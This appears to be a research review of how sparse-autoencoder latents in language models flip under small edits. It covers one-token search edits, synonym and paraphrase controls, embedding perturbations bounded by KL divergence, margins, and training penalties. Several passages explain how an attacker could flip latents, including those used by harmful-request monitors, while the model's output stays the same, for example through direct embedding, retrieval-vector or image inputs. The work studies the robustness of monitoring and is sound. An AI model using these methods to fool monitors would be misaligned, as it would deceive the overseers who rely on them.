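No study published by October 2026 appears to report KL divergence alongside latent flips caused by text edits. Lee and Heimersheim measured KL divergence, but they pushed along latent directions inside the model instead of editing the text. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used it as one of several checks on directions they built from pairs of prompts.

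Such a measurement would be cheap. The simplest form compares the distributions that follow "The previous sentence is about", one for the original text and one for the edited text. It could still miss something, because the next word may well be "the" or "a" in both cases, with the difference appearing only later. The divergence between two distributions over whole summaries takes care of that. If $P$ is the model's distribution over summaries $y$ after the original text and $Q$ the one after the edited text, then

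$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P} \sum_t D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the summary before token $t$. In practice, a researcher would let the model write a summary of the original text, place that same summary after the edited text, compute the divergence at each of its tokens and add up the results. Averaging over a few summaries gives an estimate. Each summary takes two runs of the model, and the searches for a single latent in a single text already take thousands.

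The measured changes in the model's predictions should be compared with the changes caused by substituting a synonym and a randomly chosen token at the same position. If edits that flip a latent change the predictions about as much as a synonym does, the claim that the output is stable would be well supported. If they change the predictions as much as a random token does, whether the output "barely changes" would depend on how much a random token affects the predictions, which the existing tests don't measure.

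### Whether the latent was right to change

Someone who trusts autoencoders can reply that the latents change because the new word changes the model's internal state, and the encoder is a fixed function of that state. On this view, any fault lies with the language model, whose activations are fragile, and the autoencoder describes those activations accurately.

Some of the printed examples fit this view well. In a text that begins "Her dissertation traces racial identity formation", the search replaces "racial", and latent 79427 switches off, dropping from 10th place to 6,148th. If the latent responds to race, it should have switched off. In the headline "Philippine Shares End Up 0.7 Percent", the search replaces "Percent" with "Explanation", and a latent falls from 8th place to 3,006th. A latent for percentage changes should fall there too. Both edited texts would probably pass the checks,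 since a model would still summarise the first as being about a dissertation and the second as being about shares. Passing the checks therefore doesn't show whether a latent failed or correctly responded to the loss of a detail.

Li and colleagues answer both versions of this objection by arguing that the meaning survives. If the model still summarises the text the same way, or a probe still finds the concept in the activations, then the model has kept the text's meaning, and an interpretation that changes completely is misleading. This is a good answer for the overlap results. When the edited request about insider trading shares more than half of its active latents with a question about watches, someone reading those latents would get the wrong idea of a text whose meaning the model apparently still represents. It is also a good answer for monitoring, because a person who runs an alarm cares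 whether the request is harmful, not whether the latent correctly describes some odd internal state.

The evidence is weaker for single latents, because the checks concern a broad topic and a latent usually represents something narrower. None of the chosen latents flipped in the synonym control, for which GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each text. This could be because the latents respond to real changes of meaning or because they flip only under a strong push, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

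The "Mesozoic" example is harder for defenders of the latent to explain. The edited text still contains what the latent is supposed to detect, yet the latent drops to zero at the unchanged word "hurled". The remaining defence is that the model itself processes "hurled" differently after a nonsense word, perhaps because it treats the whole sentence as garbled.

A researcher could test this defence by training a probe on the latent's own concept, using passages with and without verbs like "hurled", and applying it at the word "hurled" in the edited sentence. If the probe still detected such a verb, the information would be in the activation and the latent would have missed it. If the probe also failed, the model's representation would have changed and the latent would have been right. Li and colleagues already train probes, but only on the subject of a whole dataset, never on the concept of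 the latent they flip.

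## How small the perturbation can be

Li and colleagues call their edits "tiny", which is true by token count, since one token is the smallest possible change to a text. But one could also measure an edit by how much it changes the meaning, or by how far it moves the model's input embeddings. The smaller of two edits by one measure is often the larger by another.

| Edit | Tokens changed | Change in meaning | Move in embedding space |
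|---|---|---|---|
| "stabbed several times" becomes "stabbed many times" | 1 | slight | one jump, probably shorter than most |
| "stabbed several times" becomes "stabbed Mesozoic times" | 1 | one phrase turns into nonsense | one jump, probably a long one |
| "Profit Below Views" becomes "Profit Above Views" | 1 | good news instead of bad | one jump, probably shorter than most |
| An unrelated sentence goes in front of the text | about 8 | the original sentence keeps its meaning | undefined, because the texts differ in length |

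Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, which is the basis for the guesses in the last column. "Below" and "above" appear in the same kinds of sentences, so their embeddings may well be close even though their meanings are opposite.

Anyone can count tokens exactly, but the count depends on the vocabulary, and one mistyped letter can break a word into several tokens. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) found that substituting characters changed the model's output more than replacing whole words did. Keyboard typos were less disruptive. Replacing tokens and replacing words changed the output by similar amounts but had different effects on the model's confidence in its predictions. The number of edits is therefore a poor guide to their effect on the output unless the kind of edit is also known.

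### Why one token is a long jump

Suppose the embeddings of two tokens have the same length $R$ and a cosine similarity of $c$. The distance between them is

$$R\sqrt{2 - 2c}$$

If all token embeddings had length $R$, two unrelated tokens, with embeddings roughly at right angles, would be about $1.41R$ apart, and even a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.9 would be $0.45R$ apart. A replacement that moved the embedding by only 1% of its length would need a similarity of 0.99995, and a vocabulary is unlikely to contain a usable pair that close. Real embeddings differ in length, which makes the distances longer still. A one-token edit is the smallest change a person can type, but changing the embedding directly can perturb the model's input far less.

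### Replacing a word with a synonym

The synonym control in the published version replaces one token and changes the meaning as little as possible. Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to vary the position of the replaced token and averaged the results over its 50 versions of each text.

| Model and autoencoder | Overlap with the original text's most active latents | Chosen latents that flipped |
|---|---|---|
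| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 latents | 73.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 latents | 70.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 68.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | 66.2% | 0.0% |

An ordinary synonym thus removes 27% to 34% of the set of most active latents but flips none of the latents the researchers chose. As in the untargeted search, they chose only latents with the highest or lowest values on the text, so the latents that a synonym pushes out of the set must be other ones, presumably further down the ranking.

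Some of the latents that leave the top k may not have switched off. Under JumpReLU, the original text may have more active latents than the k that the overlap ratio compares, so a latent can drop out of the top k while still active. Llama's TopK rule keeps the same number of latents for every text (apart from a few that a floor at zero might remove), so a latent that leaves the set is off.

The control's zero rate for switching latents on is unsurprising, because the gradient-guided search also failed on those latents. Its zero rate for switching latents off is more informative. If the control used 200 texts, with 50 versions of each and five latents, it made 50,000 attempts, and a rate that rounds to 0.0% means fewer than 25 succeeded. The right comparison is with the untargeted search, which switched off 23% to 34% of such latents on one dataset in the paper's first version. The 90% rate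 is for the targeted task, which uses different latents, and Li and colleagues never tried synonyms on those.

One-token edits found by the search flip a fair share of the strongest latents, while one-token synonym swaps flip almost none. The number of tokens changed therefore can't determine whether a latent flips. The difference could come from the new word's meaning or from the direction in which its embedding moves the activation. The synonym control doesn't separate these, because a synonym is a mild change in both respects.

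In both Gemma models, the wider autoencoder lost more of its active latents, by 2.5 and 2.8 points. Two comparisons are only weak evidence of a trend, but they agree with the finding by Tian and colleagues that latents in wider autoencoders respond less reliably to similar texts.

### Adding text that leaves the request alone

A change can also involve many tokens but alter the meaning only slightly, like the added context and wrappers that Mei and Ma tested. They measured the size of the latents' response and also compared which latents were on, using the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of latents on for both texts divided by the number on for at least one. They read the latents at the last token of a phrase that appears in every version of the prompt. The examples below all start from a sentence in which Maya buys two tickets for a jazz concert.

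| Change | Example | Jaccard similarity | Share of the original's latents that switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about an office window comes first | 0.38 | 47% |
| Distractor | A note about bicycles, to be ignored, comes first | 0.36 | 49% |
| Instruction wrapper | "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.39 | 45% |
| Format wrapper | "Prompt:" | 0.38 | 48% |
| Punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 0.69 | 19% |
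| Word substitution | "Olivia" for "Maya" | 0.78 | 13% |

On average, adding context or wrappers switched off nearly half of the active latents at a phrase whose words had not changed, while local edits switched off less than a fifth. Yet local edits tend to change the meaning more. For example, replacing "Maya" with "Olivia" changes who bought the tickets, while adding the label "Prompt:" does not affect the facts of the purchase.

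Token count explains some of the pattern. Mei and Ma increased the strength of each kind of change in four steps, and the latents' response grew with it. Within a prompt, the correlation between strength and response was 0.95 for punctuation (one to eight edits), 0.74 for irrelevant context (4 to 48 added tokens) and 0.50 for format wrappers (about 3 to 29). They didn't measure the different kinds on a common scale, so it's unclear whether eight tokens of irrelevant context disturb the latents more than eight tokens of punctuation. In the Pythia model, most of the effect depends on attention. When they stopped the model from attending to the added context, the response fell to between 5% and 10% of its original size.

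In Mei and Ma's study, 87% of the latents stayed on after a word substitution, compared with 66% to 73% after a synonym substitution in the study by Li and colleagues. The studies used different models, but where they read the latents may matter as much. Li and colleagues read them at the word "about", where the model gathers information from the whole text. Mei and Ma read them at the end of an unchanged phrase, so their latents partly describe that phrase. Ten of Mei and Ma's 27 autoencoders also use ReLU, where a latent can count as switched off after a small drop from a value already near zero.

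The changes had less effect on classifiers built from many latents. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers to detect harmful prompts from the latents of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, then applied the same six changes, which altered between 4.2% and 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions. On Llama, stray punctuation changed 7.1% of decisions and an irrelevant sentence 7.5%, although the sentence typically replaces far more latents. A classifier that adds up hundreds of latents (415 for Gemma and 862 for Llama) can evidently still work after losing many of them, unlike an alarm that depends on one latent. The classifiers were already weak, missing 23% and 33% of harmful prompts before any change. Mei and Ma did not measure the models' next-token predictions, so their results show how much the latents change under harmless rewording but not whether the output stayed the same.

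### Changes smaller than a token

Someone who can edit the embeddings directly is free of the vocabulary and can add a vector $\delta$ of any length. The question then has a simple answer for very small changes. Let $e$ stand for the embeddings, $a(e)$ for the pre-activation of one latent, and $m$ for its margin. Let $g$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the embeddings. (In the token search, $g$ was the gradient of a loss. Here it is the gradient of the score itself.) Then

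$$a(e + \delta) \approx a(e) + g \cdot \delta$$

To flip the latent, $g \cdot \delta$ has to reach $m$ in size. The argument is then the same as at the activation, with $g$ in place of the encoder row, and the shortest change that flips the latent has length

$$\|\delta\|_{\min} \approx \frac{m}{\|g\|}$$

The gradient is $g = J^{\top}w$, where $w$ is the encoder row and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activation $h$ with respect to the embeddings. So $g$ includes the effect of every layer between the embeddings and the activation. The earlier JumpReLU latent has a margin of 0.3 and is 0.2 from flipping at the activation. If the layers magnify changes along its row so that $\|g\|$ is 6, the latent is 0.05 from flipping at the embeddings. If the layers shrink those changes so that $\|g\|$ is 0.6, it is 0.5 away.

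The smallest change that switches a latent is shorter when every token can change than when only one can. The squared length of the full gradient is the sum of its squared lengths at each position, so if 25 tokens matter equally, the shortest change across all of them is a fifth as long as the shortest change at one. For a TopK autoencoder, both the margin and the gradient have to be computed from the difference between the latent's score and that of the latent it competes with for a place in the top k.

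The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much larger a token swap is than an aimed change with the same effect on the score. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a jump in a random direction has about 1/64 of its length along $g$. The best of 128,000 random jumps would have about 4.4 times that share, or 7% of its length. If that jump is $1.41R$ long, it moves the score about as much as an aimed change of $0.1R$, so swapping in the best token in Llama's vocabulary would move the input about fourteen times further than necessary. The factor could be quite different, because real embeddings are not randomly arranged and a straight-line estimate is least reliable for long jumps.

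### Holding the output still

The shortest change to the embeddings takes no account of what the model predicts. One can add a limit on the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after the change. For small $\delta$, the divergence is approximately

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F \delta, \qquad F = \sum_t P(t)\, s_t s_t^{\top}$$

Here $s_t$ is the gradient of $\ln P(t)$ with respect to the embeddings, and $F$ is the *Fisher matrix* of the next-token distribution. The expression has no term proportional to $\delta$ because the divergence has its minimum value of zero at $\delta = 0$. The quantity $\delta^{\top}F\delta$ is the average squared change in the tokens' log-probabilities, weighted by each token's probability.

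In the earlier example, "The cat sat on the", the approximation (half the weighted average of the squared log-probability changes) gives 0.001 for edit A, 0.18 for edit B and 0.71 for edit C. The exact divergences are 0.001, 0.19 and 0.63, so the approximation is good as long as the probabilities don't change much.

The task is now to find the shortest $\delta$ with $g \cdot \delta = m$ that keeps the divergence under a chosen limit. The solution has the form

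$$\delta = m\,\frac{(I + \mu F)^{-1} g}{g^{\top}(I + \mu F)^{-1} g}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mu$ is a number that starts at zero, when there is no limit, and grows as the limit gets stricter. A larger $\mu$ turns the change away from directions that affect the output.

This can happen in two dimensions. Let $g = (3, 4)$ and $m = 1$, and let $F$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 0 and 1. The prediction then responds only to the second coordinate, while the latent responds to both.

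| Limit on KL divergence | Change | Length | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.20 | 0.013 |
| 0.005 | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.22 | 0.005 |
| Zero | (0.33, 0) | 0.33 | 0 |

In the first row, the change points along $g$ and has length 1/5. Its second coordinate is 0.16, which gives a divergence of ½ × 0.16² = 0.0128. In the last row, the change uses only the first coordinate, which has to be 1/3 to raise the score by $3 \times 1/3 = 1$. The output stays the same, to this order of approximation, but the change is 1.67 times as long as in the first row. The middle row is a good compromise, with 61% less divergence than the first row for a change 12% longer.

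If $g$ is $(0, 5)$ instead, the shortest change that flips the latent is still 0.2 long, but the latent responds only to the coordinate that the prediction uses, so any change that flips it causes a divergence of at least 0.02. Such a latent would be a good monitor because it flips only when the model's prediction changes. How easily a real latent can be flipped without changing the output therefore depends on how much of its gradient lies in directions that don't affect the output.

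There is some reason to expect many such directions. If only ten tokens have a realistic chance of coming next, $F$ is close to zero in all but about nine of the 4,096 dimensions of a single Llama 3 8B embedding. Keeping the predictions the same across a whole 20-token summary might constrain about 180 directions. That would leave most directions free, but some of those could affect later predictions, and nobody has measured how latents' gradients are spread across directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did measure 70-fold differences in sensitivity, which at least shows that some directions affect the output far less than others.

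### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have limited the size of the change to a language model's embeddings and counted how many latents flip. The derivation is therefore theoretical, and the lengths 0.2 and 0.33 are not estimates for any real model.

The closest measurement is Karl Li's count of how often changing one latent inside the model changes which latents are active at the next layer. He also tested whether first-order estimates like the ones above work in a real network. He used derivatives to predict how each score at the next layer would move, applied the TopK rule to the predicted scores, and compared the result with a real run of the model. For zeroing one latent in Pythia-70M, the median error was 12% of the true change in latent values, compared with 74% when he used the same derivatives but assumed that the set of active latents stayed the same.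 First-order estimates can therefore be quite accurate across one layer, but the errors may accumulate over the roughly twenty layers between the embeddings and layer 20 of Llama.

Images offer a partial parallel, because pixels can change by nearly continuous amounts. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) includes a preliminary comparison of the active latents of a vision transformer, an image model, on original images, attacked images and images with random noise. The token experiments lack a baseline like the random noise. But attacks on image classifiers normally aim to change the classifier's answer, so a latent that changes along with the answer may reflect a real change in the model's computation.

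Experiments on model outputs show how much control continuous changes give. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Fort (2025) changed only the embeddings of the first few tokens of a text, optimising them until the model produced a continuation he had picked. In one case he altered 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the embedding of the first word of "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =", and the model answered "turtle". By changing all 1,024 numbers in that embedding, he could make the model recite a 40-token passage of a poem.

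In Pythia-70M, Fort also found that one freely chosen embedding could dictate about 24 output tokens, while dictating one output token took about eight replaced input tokens, a difference of about 200 times. He put no limit on the size of the changes, so these results don't show that small ones suffice. The 25 changes in the "turtle" example form a vector of length about 18, with single entries as large as 8.2. He also wanted the output to change and didn't measure latents. Still, an optimiser that can choose the model's next 24 tokens with no size limit could probably also flip a latent while keeping the predictions fixed.

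Most users of a language model can't make such changes because they can only type text. Fort points out two exceptions. Some retrieval systems insert stored documents into the model as vectors, without turning them back into tokens, so whoever controls those vectors controls part of the model's input directly. Models that accept images also place vectors computed from the image between the word embeddings. A person who supplies the image can move those vectors almost continuously by making small changes to its pixels, though only as far as the image encoder allows. If a monitor reads latents in such a model, the one-token limit would understate how finely an attacker can adjust the input.

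## Which latents flip most easily

The length of the shortest change that flips a latent is its margin divided by the length of its gradient. A latent should therefore flip easily if its score is close to the cutoff or changes sharply with the input. Nobody appears to have measured both quantities across a whole autoencoder. Researchers have instead compared groups of latents, such as those with high and low scores on a text, and their findings depend on how they formed the groups.

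### Latents that never turned on

The search by Li and colleagues never turned on a text's lowest-scoring latents. It did turn on more than half of the latents that were off for the original text but strongly on for an unrelated text.

They write that the failures are "most likely due to dead latents". They don't report checking whether the latents they chose ever turn on, so this is a conjecture, but it's reasonable because dead latents can be very common. When Huang and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 9B, only 51.5% of the latents turned on in their data, compared with 96.7% in their GPT-2 autoencoders with 12,288 latents.

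But the success rate could also be zero if every latent were alive, because the researchers chose the latents with the lowest of about 131,000 scores, which were the furthest below the cutoff on that text. For example, a latent that responds to Finnish verb endings could well have one of the lowest scores on "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views", and one new word might raise it by thousands of places without turning it on. One could distinguish the two explanations with little compute by running the autoencoder over several million tokens of ordinary text, discarding every latent that never turns on, and repeating the search on the lowest-scoring latents that remain. If the success rate stayed near zero, distance from the cutoff would be the better explanation.

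Li and colleagues call the latents in the targeted tasks "guaranteed to be manipulatable" because each is on for one of the two texts and off for the other. That doesn't guarantee that one new token can switch them, so the success rate for turning them on is a real finding, but it applies only to latents that another short text already turns on at the end of the same added phrase.

How often latents can be switched off also depends on which ones are chosen. Switching off worked on most latents in the targeted task but on only about 30% of those with the highest values on the text. Li and colleagues suggest that many of these high-value latents are almost always active. The almost always active latents would include those that respond to the added phrase, because editing the sentence before the phrase cannot remove it.

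Margins could explain the gap just as well, because the latents with the highest values tend to have the widest margins. For example, the success rate would be 30% if seven of ten latents responded to the added phrase and the search always flipped the other three, or if all ten responded to the sentence but seven had margins too wide for one token to close. The targeted task doesn't show which explanation is right, because its first version ranks latents by how little the unrelated text activates them. Some may have been barely on for the edited text, although the printed examples mostly start among the ten highest scores.

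### Readable latents at their strongest examples

Li and colleagues used Neuronpedia to pick two latents in Gemma 2 9B with clear meanings. Latent 73147 at layer 29 is for words like "hurled", and latent 66255 at layer 35 is listed with the words "was", "has" and "is". Each search started from the sentence that activates the latent most strongly, where its margin should be about as wide as it ever gets. Replacing one word still reduced the activation to zero.

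These are the three edits that switched off latent 66255 in the sentence about lard, sunflower oil and cholesterol.

| Where the latent was on | Original token | Replacement | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lipids", the end of "phospholipids" | the start of "cirrhogenic" | "Swedish" | 22 words earlier |
| "blood" | "on" | "Elaboración" | 12 words earlier |
| "was" | "the" | "rawDesc" | 5 words earlier |

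A wide margin therefore doesn't always keep a latent from flipping. In these cases the score must have fallen a long way, so the score must react strongly to words some distance back in the sentence.

It is less clear that switching off was an error. Both latents were strongly on at words that don't fit their lists. "Radio" and "post" aren't verbs of motion, and "lipids" and "blood" aren't forms of "be" or "have". Latent 66255 may respond to something like a long subject whose verb hasn't appeared yet. If so, replacing "on" with a Spanish noun breaks that structure, and the latent arguably should switch off.

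Li and colleagues guess that these latents are vulnerable because they respond selectively to specific meanings, rather than staying consistently high or low. This is close to their explanation for the targeted tasks, since any latent that isn't dead or always on is somewhat selective. A stronger guess would be that, among latents that switch on and off normally, the more interpretable ones flip more easily. Two cases can't support that, because the researchers chose both and tried no latents with vague labels for comparison. A proper test would draw several hundred latents at random, rate how interpretable each is, and run the same search at each latent's strongest example.

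They also found that replacing a word worked better than adding a suffix in this setting, which is unsurprising because they read the latents at words that come before any suffix.

### Latents close to the cutoff

Huang and colleagues, in a study from September 2026, tested margins more systematically. They measured how often a latent stays on when a text keeps its meaning but changes its wording, and defined this *sensitivity* as

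$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\;\mathbb{P}_{x' \sim \text{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x') = 1\big]$$

Here $A_i(x)$ is 1 if latent $i$ is on for text $x$, and $\text{Para}(x)$ is the set of possible paraphrases of $x$. A sensitivity of 0.6 means that when the latent is on for a text, it is also on for 60% of that text's paraphrases.

GPT-4o wrote two paraphrases of each of 150 texts, and the researchers checked by hand that the paraphrases preserved the meaning. They kept 295 pairs and used 148 of them for the main comparisons. They then ran GPT-2 small on both texts in each pair, averaged each text's layer 8 activations over all its tokens, and gave the average to the autoencoder.

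Rare latents (on for 0.5% to 5% of activations) were less sensitive in the largest autoencoder than in the smallest, but the largest had both more latents and a larger K. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers trained three autoencoders for each of the nine combinations of three widths and three values of K.

| Setting | Values | Rare latents that stayed on |
|---|---|---|
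| K | 32, 64, 128 | 64.5%, 59.1%, 49.7% |
| Number of latents | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 57.5%, 58.9%, 57.0% |

Raising K from 32 to 128 reduced the reliability of rare latents by nearly 15 points, while width made almost no difference. The same increase in K reduced the widest autoencoder's reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89.

They attribute this to a larger K moving the cutoff down to where many latents have nearly equal scores. As K grew, the share of cases in which the last latent kept scored less than 0.01 above the first one left out rose from 10% to 27% to 54%. To test whether the margin predicts which latents drop out, they sorted latents by margin into eight equal groups, six of which are shown here.

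| Margin above the cutoff | Average rank before | Average rank after | Left the top 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.16 | 120 | 156 | 94.1% |
| 0.34–0.56 | 88 | 120 | 83.0% |
| 0.88–1.31 | 56 | 80 | 44.7% |
| 1.31–2.1 | 41 | 57 | 20.3% |
| 2.1–4.5 | 26 | 38 | 8.0% |
| over 4.5 | 10 | 13 | 0.6% |

The trend is very strong, but these aren't quite flip rates. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs, so they seem to include every latent in the top 128. Some of those latents had scores at or below zero, so they were never on. Huang and colleagues say this is true of a substantial share of the latents that dropped out.

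Another of their tests gives a weaker result. It compares the margins of one latent that dropped out and one that stayed. The one that dropped out had the smaller margin 73% of the time at layer 8 and 75% to 85% of the time at six other layers. Chance is 50%, and the eight groups in the table would imply about 90%.

A check by Huang and colleagues avoids the problem because it counts only latents that were on. They tested 9,174 cases on a public JumpReLU autoencoder for layer 14 of Gemma 2 9B, and defined the margin as a latent's score minus its own threshold. Paraphrasing switched off 61.8% of the latents nearest their thresholds and 1.5% of those furthest above them. This is the better evidence for the flips Li and colleagues found, since they also used JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B.

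### Whether rarity matters

The GPT-2 rates come from activations averaged over tokens, so they are hard to apply to a monitor that reads one token at a time. A latent's score on an averaged activation is the average of its scores on the individual tokens. If a latent scores 6 at one token and −1 at the other 29 tokens of a text, its average is (6 − 29) / 30, or about −0.8, so it is off for the averaged activation although it was strongly on at that one token. The latents that stay on are those with fairly high scores throughout the text.

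One of Huang and colleagues' controls suggests that many of these latents have little to do with the particular text. Rare latents, which are on for at most 5% of activations, should seldom be on for an unrelated text, but a rare latent that was on for one text was also on for a paraphrase of a different text 45% of the time. Averaged activations therefore seem to turn on many of the same latents whatever the text is about.

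The evidence that rare latents are more fragile is also weaker than it looks. In the widest autoencoder, 2,599 latents count as rare, 511 as medium (on for 5% to 50% of activations) and 24 as common. The researchers left out another 8,758 or so, about three-quarters of the latents that ever turned on, because they were on for less than 0.5% of activations and had too few cases. The "documentation links" latent on Neuronpedia, on for 0.006% of tokens, would be among them.

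Medium-frequency latents stayed on in 61.7% of cases, only slightly more than the 58.5% for rare ones. In autoencoders trained on a tenth as much data, the order reversed, and rare latents stayed on more often (74.8%) than medium-frequency ones (66.1%). The reliable difference is between a couple of dozen latents that are on most of the time and all the others. Margin predicts flips better than rarity does, and rarity seems to matter mainly because latents that are nearly always on usually have high scores.

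### Training an autoencoder to flip less

Huang and colleagues used the margin finding to change the training. For each pair of a text $x$ and its paraphrase $x'$, they look at the latents that are on for $x$ and compare their scores on $x'$ with those of the eight best latents left out there. If a latent doesn't beat these rivals by a small amount $\gamma$, it adds a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rank} = \lambda \; \mathbb{E}_{i \in S(x)} \big[\gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big]_+$$

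$S(x)$ is the set of latents that are on for $x$, $a_i(x')$ is the score of latent $i$ on the paraphrase, and $B(x')$ is a smooth average of the eight rivals' scores, weighted toward the higher ones. The plus sign on the brackets means that negative values count as zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $\gamma$ = 0.01 and rivals at 1.45, a latent that falls to 1.30 on the paraphrase has a penalty of 0.16 before weighting, while one at 1.50 has none.

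The penalty raised the share of rare latents that stayed on from 58.5% to 70.7% on the 148 pairs. The researchers had used those pairs to choose $\lambda$ and the number of rivals, so they also tested the finished autoencoders on 856 other texts. There the share rose by 8.83 points, from 46.7% to 55.5%, while reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888. Without the penalty, the share differed by almost 12 points between the two sets of texts, which is more than the gain, so these rates depend heavily on the texts.

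They also tried the more obvious remedy of forcing a wide gap at the cutoff. This halved the share of cases with a gap under 0.01, but the reconstruction error quadrupled, about a quarter of the latents went dead, and rare latents stayed on less often than before. The successful penalty made the autoencoder more stable while leaving the share of gaps under 0.01 at 54%, so small gaps at the cutoff don't fully explain why latents flip.

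Much of the gain may come from latents staying on more often, whatever the text. In a related measure, the share of rare latents that stayed on for the true paraphrase rose by 6.5 points, and the share that were on for the paraphrase of a different text rose by 5.5. A latent that is on for more texts flips less, but it is also less informative. The penalty did nothing useful on Gemma 2 9B (a change of −0.8 points). Nobody has run a token search against an autoencoder trained this way, and a penalty that reduces accidental flips may give little protection against an attacker who looks for the worst token.

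### Texts that resemble a latent's examples

Tian and colleagues measured a latent's sensitivity using new texts similar to those that activate it. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate the latent, ten of them from its strongest activations, and asked for ten more of the same kind. Given passages about watermelons, for example, it might write a sorbet recipe that includes watermelon. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

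In the human check, people compared 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a latent against that latent's real examples, without knowing which texts were generated. They rated 79% of the generated texts "indistinguishable" from the examples and only one "unrelated". They rated real examples that the researchers had mixed in "indistinguishable" 83% of the time.

In a Gemma Scope autoencoder with a million latents, 1,347 of the 2,061 latents tested scored 0.9 or more for readability. Of these, 82 (about 6%) turned on for at most half of the new texts they should respond to, and 23 for at most a fifth. Across all the tested latents, readability and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.24. This is slight evidence against the guess that readable latents are easier to flip, although ordinary rewording is a much milder test than a search for changes that flip them. How often a latent is on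 had almost no correlation with sensitivity (−0.06).

Average sensitivity declined modestly with width. In Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues describe a known effect that could contribute, called *feature absorption*. Training rewards the autoencoder for using fewer latents, so a latent for mathematics stays off for a text about algebra when a narrower algebra latent turns on instead. A wider autoencoder has room for more narrow latents. If absorption causes the trend, one new word that turns on a narrow latent might also switch off a broad one, but nobody seems to have tested this.

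These averages are probably too high for autoencoders as a whole. The researchers kept only latents that had at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens and still turned on for at least 90% of those passages after shortening. This removed 51% of the latents they sampled at the smallest width and 79% at the largest.

Tian and colleagues also found that autoencoders with more active latents have higher sensitivity, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found when they raised K. Different starting points probably explain the difference. In this invented example, paraphrasing lowers the scores of five latents, and the cutoff is either high (few latents on) or low (many on).

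| Latent | Score on the original | Score on the paraphrase | Cutoff 1.5 | Cutoff 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.6 | stays on | stays on |
| B | 2.0 | 1.2 | switches off | stays on |
| C | 1.3 | 0.9 | never on | switches off |
| D | 1.2 | 0.8 | never on | switches off |
| E | 1.1 | 0.7 | never on | switches off |

Lowering the cutoff reduces the share of active latents that stay on from one in two to two in five, because C, D and E now count as active and all have thin margins. This is roughly what Huang and colleagues measured. Tian and colleagues start mostly from the strongest activations, which is like looking only at A and B, where the share rises from one in two to two in two. Both results can be correct, because a lower cutoff makes a latent more reliable on clear cases but also adds many weak activations that disappear easily.

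"Rare" also means different things in the two studies. In the million-latent autoencoder, about 107 latents are on for each token, so a typical latent is on for about 0.01% of tokens. The least frequent of Huang and colleagues' rare latents is on about 50 times as often.

### Why synonyms flipped none of the chosen latents

Paraphrasing can switch off a large share of latents even though synonyms flipped none of the ones that Li and colleagues chose. They chose the five highest-scoring latents on a text, which would all fall in the last row of Huang and colleagues' table, where rewording the whole text removed 0.6% of latents. A single synonym should remove even fewer.

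A search can still flip latents that ordinary rewording almost never does, as a formula from Huang and colleagues helps to show. If a change of wording moves a latent's margin by a random amount with a bell-shaped distribution, the chance that the latent switches off is

$$\Pr[\text{off}] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-m - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $m$ is the margin, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and the standard deviation of the movement, and $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $t$. Suppose the average movement is zero, and compare one random change with a search that tries 1,000 independent ones and keeps the best.

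| Margin | One random change | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 100% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 100% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 74% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.003% | 3% |

A latent with a margin of three standard deviations would look stable under ordinary rewording, but a search would usually flip it. The figures are only illustrative. Real searches use gradients, which should make them more effective than random trials, but they also retry many of the same tokens, which makes them less effective. Nonsense words also move scores further than synonyms do. Even so, a low flip rate under paraphrase is weak evidence that a latent will withstand an attacker, while a thin margin makes it easy to flip in both settings.

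### Latents that don't reappear in a second training run

Researchers also call a latent unstable if it doesn't reappear when they retrain the autoencoder on the same activations from a different random starting point. This is separate from flipping, which is a change between two texts in one autoencoder.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and K = 64. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent whose decoder column pointed in a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between.

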